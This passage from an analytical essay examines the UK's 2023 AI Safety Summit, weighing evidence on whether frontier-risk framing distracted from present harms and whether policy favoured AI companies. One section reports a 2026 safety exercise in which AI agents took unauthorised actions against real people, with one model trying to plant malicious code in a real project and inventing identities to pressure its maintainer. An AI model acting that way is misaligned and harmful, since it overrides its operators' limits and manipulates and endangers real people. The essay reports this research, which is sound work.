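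Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned one group of people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the writing uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

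The catastrophe headlines did raise concern about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they increased ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. The results for immediate harms, which are the ones that matter for the distraction claim, were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
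|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that a difference this large would be unusual if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, because testing many makes chance findings more likely. If catastrophe headlines distracted people, the effects should be negative. Only one effect is negative, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger June study. In every June group, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

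This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, but weaker evidence about Britain, because the one negative result came from the only study with British participants.

The experiments also provide little evidence about ministers. Participants spent a few minutes reading five headlines and could rate two dangers highly without taking money from either. A minister drawing up a budget or a parliamentary timetable has to divide limited money or time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

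### Were the frontier risks speculative?

Frontier risks were largely speculative in 2023, and the roundtable chairs said nearly as much, but an uncertain danger can still deserve attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it has to be before it can safely be ignored. That is a good reason to hold a summit on frontier risks, though it doesn't establish how much of a government's effort they should get.

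The loss-of-control group at Bletchley Park found the AI systems of 2023 fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, were poor at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. By the summer of 2026, the evidence had changed so much that none of these reasons was very reassuring.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran a cyber security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

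The institute's staff had made this easier by giving the agents internet access, switching off safeguards that developers normally apply, and sometimes setting up the task so that it looked impossible within the rules. They were also unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional exercise.

The October follow-up makes that last doubt less comforting. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This is an example of a capable system ignoring limits that its operators took for granted, though it is some way short of humanity losing control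 of AI.

The evidence on misuse is stronger because it comes from real incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026), published by the news site The Record, reported that the NCSC said on 24 November 2026 it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Cyber attacks were one of the summit's main examples of misuse, and AI's part in them is no longer speculative.

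These attacks still fall short of the catastrophe that the countries feared. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply, often with low-cost open models. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier while warning of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This fits Ciaran Martin's warning about neglected software flaws. It also supports Davies and Birtwistle's view that a model can do damage without being at the frontier, although the cheap models of 2026 are far more capable than the best ones of 2023.

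The evidence on the most extreme risks is still mainly forecasts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents on average put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false or misleading information, which the summit's critics counted as a present harm. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they are opinions about events that have not happened, but they suggest that many specialists take both kinds of danger seriously.

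### Whether the summit displaced action on present harms

The critics could be wrong that frontier risks are speculative and still be right that present harms were neglected. Evidence of AI-assisted cyber attacks doesn't show how many job applicants biased software turns away, or whether ministers would have done more for those applicants without a summit.

The timing counts against the strongest version of the displacement claim. Ministers chose to rely on existing regulators in March 2023, so the gaps in regulation that affect the rejected applicant already existed when Sunak announced the summit. Ministers had also never intended the taskforce's £100 million for tackling discrimination.

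The government's record looks worse after the summit. A minister told Parliament on 9 November that the response to the white paper consultation would appear by the end of the year, but it came out in February 2024. The delay was short and could have had many causes. The £10 million for regulators' skills, a tenth of the taskforce's original budget, is stronger evidence against the government, though it doesn't show that regulators would otherwise have received more.

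The critics' best evidence is probably the legislation ministers have since considered. Labour's promised AI bill was for the most powerful models, and the government's October 2026 amendment deals with cyber security. Both follow the summit's narrow meaning of safety. Neither had become law by early December 2026, so people worried about frontier risks also lacked the binding rules they wanted. The gaps analysis that Clark requested in 2023 would have taken little away from work on frontier models, yet a Commons committee was still working on that analysis three years later.

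## Whether the policy favoured industry

Critics of Sunak's AI policy often treated three claims as one: that AI companies had privileged access to ministers, that this access changed policy, and that the policy served the companies at the public's expense. Meetings and guest lists are enough to show access. Showing that access changed policy requires more evidence, ideally of a decision that ministers would have made differently if the companies had stayed away. To show that the public lost out, critics would have to compare the policy with a realistic alternative that would have been worse for the companies and better for everyone else.

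*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that industry influence brought about. By that definition, a useful policy that a company lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad policy that industry didn't influence. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the idea in 1971, thought that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the risk of capture is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this was true of AI in 2023, which is a reason to take the charge of capture seriously but doesn't prove it.

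### The May meeting and the guest list

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. They also discussed voluntary safety measures and international cooperation on regulation, and the three executives agreed to work with the government's new taskforce. Sunak was therefore agreeing a public position on AI governance with the heads of three companies that his government might later have to regulate.

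Accounts differ on how far the summit was the companies' idea. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three visitors argued that Britain could lead one. But TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by turning the conversation to risk, then invited them to a summit the government was already planning. Two people who knew about the meeting told the magazine that Sunak had asked why the executives had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement only became public six days later, so either Sunak knew about it in advance or someone's recollection is slightly wrong. Both accounts could be broadly right if the companies argued for a summit that the government already wanted.

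Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, expected about 100 attendees, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The published list had 40 "industry and related organisations". UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 of these as technology companies and 20 of the 40 as headquartered in the United States.

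The UK government's list of participants also included civil society groups, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which had signed the open letter against the summit's narrow focus. But the list put civil society and academia in one category, along with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company. It is therefore a poor guide to how many independent critics attended. An invitation to the two-day summit in November also gave less influence than a meeting with the prime minister in May, when the government was still deciding what the summit would cover.

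The summit's most famous moment came after it closed, when Sunak interviewed Elon Musk, whose start-up xAI had attended. The Irish News (2023) reported that Musk would stream the conversation on Thursday night. A commentator for GZERO Media thought that Sunak "looked like a proud student". Experts worried about this kind of deference in seven of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted for a study mainly about American policy. One said politicians wanted to be near "the cool tech CEO". But Sunak's interview with Musk is very weak evidence of industry influence, because the countries had agreed the Bletchley Declaration the day before. Musk also predicted that AI would eliminate a great many jobs, an unlikely message for an industry lobbyist and a subject the summit had barely discussed.

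### Two investors in government

Ian Hogarth, the head of the taskforce, had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. He reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* presented his commercial experience and connections across the AI sector as qualifications for the job. He agreed to measures against financial conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but these could not address the influence of his friendships or ways of thinking.

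Hogarth, however, is a weak example of industry influence in government. He had signed the pause letter and had written of AI development that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The taskforce's move towards safety came with his appointment, and a government working mainly for AI companies would more likely have left its focus unchanged. Labour later kept him on. When ministers said that the institute would not focus on bias, Fortune (2025) quoted him, as its chair, insisting that its focus had been on security "from the start", although Sunak had also asked it to look at social harms.

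Clifford's career offers critics more evidence. He ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies, and after organising the summit for Sunak's Conservative government he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Labour. Ministers accepted almost all of the plan's 50 recommendations, which included more investment in computing infrastructure and wider use of AI in public services. His two roles show that both parties trusted an investor's advice, but they don't show that a professor or a trade unionist in the same job would have come up with a different summit.

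Sunak took paid advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, 15 months after leaving office, and said he would give the money to charity. Jobs he took in 2025 can't prove anything about a decision in 2023. But people worry about such moves even when nobody has done a favour for anyone, partly because politicians can guess which industries may hire them later.

### Whose word "frontier" was

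Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the 2023 paper that did much to spread the phrase "frontier AI regulation". That year OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and the British taskforce put "Frontier AI" in its name. Companies and ministers had clearly come to share a vocabulary that company staff had helped to shape.

In 15 of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted, experts mentioned agenda-setting, more than any other channel of industry influence. The one expert from a British think tank described companies holding workshops for policymakers to frame which harms from AI mattered most. The Bletchley summit fits that description because its focus on frontier dangers kept the conversation on problems that only a few laboratories could claim to understand.

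However, the word "frontier" also singled out those laboratories as the ones to regulate. Its supporters wanted duties for only a handful of developers, and it would be strange for those developers to ask for such duties unless they also kept out competitors. Some critics feared that frontier rules would centralise power. This was never tested in Britain, because neither Sunak nor his successors passed any such rules.

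### Access to the models, on the companies' terms

The best evidence of influence concerns the model access that the companies promised in May and Sunak announced in June. The promise was for "early or priority access", and The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share. Officials were still trying to work that out, according to TIME. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. Officials had decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more, and they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

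The government asked the companies for their models' weights, the companies refused, and the government changed its position. That is influence, but the change also has a fairly innocent explanation. Handing over the weights would have created another place they could be stolen from, and officials found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The two sides then compromised on privacy. The government would test models on the companies' own computers, and the companies would not log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves.

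Defenders can also say that the government had nobody else to talk to, because only the developers held the models. Any official who wanted to test one in 2023 needed either their help or a new law, which would have taken much longer. Under the voluntary approach, the AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, including at least three frontier models that had not yet been released. Until then such tests had taken place only inside the companies, which had a commercial reason to proceed whatever the results. Government testing gave ministers a source of information besides the companies themselves.

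A tester that depends on companies' goodwill has to be tactful. The institute often didn't disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Those reasons may be good, but outsiders had no way to check them.

### "Marking their own homework"

Sunak defended this arrangement at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, that even they didn't always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had incentives to compete on speed. He concluded that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He called encouraging innovation a point of principle and asked how anyone could write laws for something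 "we don't yet fully understand".

The first half of this argument is good, and it undermines the second. If developers have both the motive and the opportunity to overlook dangers, that is a reason to require them to submit their models for testing. Parliament could pass such a law without understanding the models, because the purpose of testing would be to learn about them. Sunak offered government testing but left companies to decide whether to submit their models. ITPro Today noted that he gave few specifics about whether they would be legally obliged to, and Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals.

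In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's premise that AI was poorly understood "overly bleak", given how much research already existed on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is most persuasive for older systems, such as software that scores CVs. Sunak had a point about the newest models, because their developers kept finding abilities they hadn't expected.

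Waiting for better evidence also has a bad history. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares the AI debate with those over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies denied risks to delay rules. Sunak, by contrast, published the government's own analysis of the dangers, quoted the extinction statement and funded research that might have embarrassed the companies. But a developer facing no legal duties benefits from the delay even if the minister responsible is sincere.

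Sunak said openly that leadership in safe AI would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment". OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened London offices in the previous year.

Businesses did not all want the same thing from Rishi Sunak. The CBI (2023), Britain's main employers' group, welcomed his refusal to rush into regulation but also asked for "immediate effective governance". ITPro titled its article *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*. Most companies buy AI rather than build it. If the policy favoured anybody, it favoured AI developers, somewhat to the disadvantage of their customers.

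Some developers were asking for rules. Eight days before he met Sunak, Altman had told a US Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. Experts told Wei and colleagues that some executives who make such requests may sincerely believe in regulation, while others may want to turn their existing practices into law so that rivals bear the same costs. Wei and colleagues add that many companies are much less supportive in private than in public. Even so, it is harder to blame the companies for a government's decision not to require licences when the head of the leading company is publicly asking for one.

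### From "inaction man" to "humility"

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman in 2023, thought the Bletchley Declaration was far too weak. He demanded binding requirements on companies developing powerful AI and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave dangers but then declined to act quickly.

By the end of 2024 Kyle, now technology secretary, sounded quite different. He said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the entire British state, so ministers should act "with a bit of sense of humility" and use the statecraft they had previously reserved for other countries. The government did not introduce the binding rules in Labour's manifesto. Ritchie and colleagues suggest this may have been partly because it feared losing overseas investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. In January 2025 the government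 replaced the chair of the competition regulator after judging the regulator's plans for promoting growth insufficient. OpenAI later agreed a partnership with the government and said it would expand its London office, which already had more than 100 staff.

Ministers often find governing harder than opposition, and Kyle may simply have learned more about the subject. But his change of tone suggests that Sunak's enthusiasm for Silicon Valley doesn't fully explain British policy, since a Labour minister with a manifesto promise and a large majority reached much the same position. If ministers already worry that companies might leave, those companies can influence policy without threatening to go.

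### Whether this was capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make the broadest academic case for capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation, from lobbying to hyping their products, and looked for them in 100 news articles, many from the months around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. Ten involved people moving between government and industry, including three in Britain. They also cite the delay to the UK's AI bill as an example of governments weakening rules, and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

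That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but the initial disagreement suggests that identifying capture is partly a matter of judgment. One mechanism on the list is a government adopting industry's framing of an issue, and Sunak's speech would probably qualify. But the Royal Society had argued against overarching AI regulation in 2017, so a minister could have picked up that view without meeting any chief executives. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of this affected regulatory outcomes.

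Companies clearly had privileged access to the British government in 2023. There is good evidence that they influenced the terms of model testing, and they plausibly influenced the summit's agenda, but there is little sign that they influenced the decision not to legislate. The white paper came out eight weeks before the May meeting, and Boris Johnson's government had already adopted the "pro-innovation" label in 2021. Companies may have lobbied for that approach earlier, but the meetings that critics complained about came too late to have caused it.

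The claim that the companies benefited to the public's detriment is the least certain. Developers avoided legal duties, which benefited them, and Britain went without powers that it later considered taking. Showing that people were worse off would require evidence of a dangerous model that compulsory testing would have stopped, or of rules for everyday AI that ministers abandoned because a developer objected. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American policy was captured either, despite lobbying on a much larger scale. Drafts of the white paper and the minutes of the May meeting would be better evidence than another count of the guest list.
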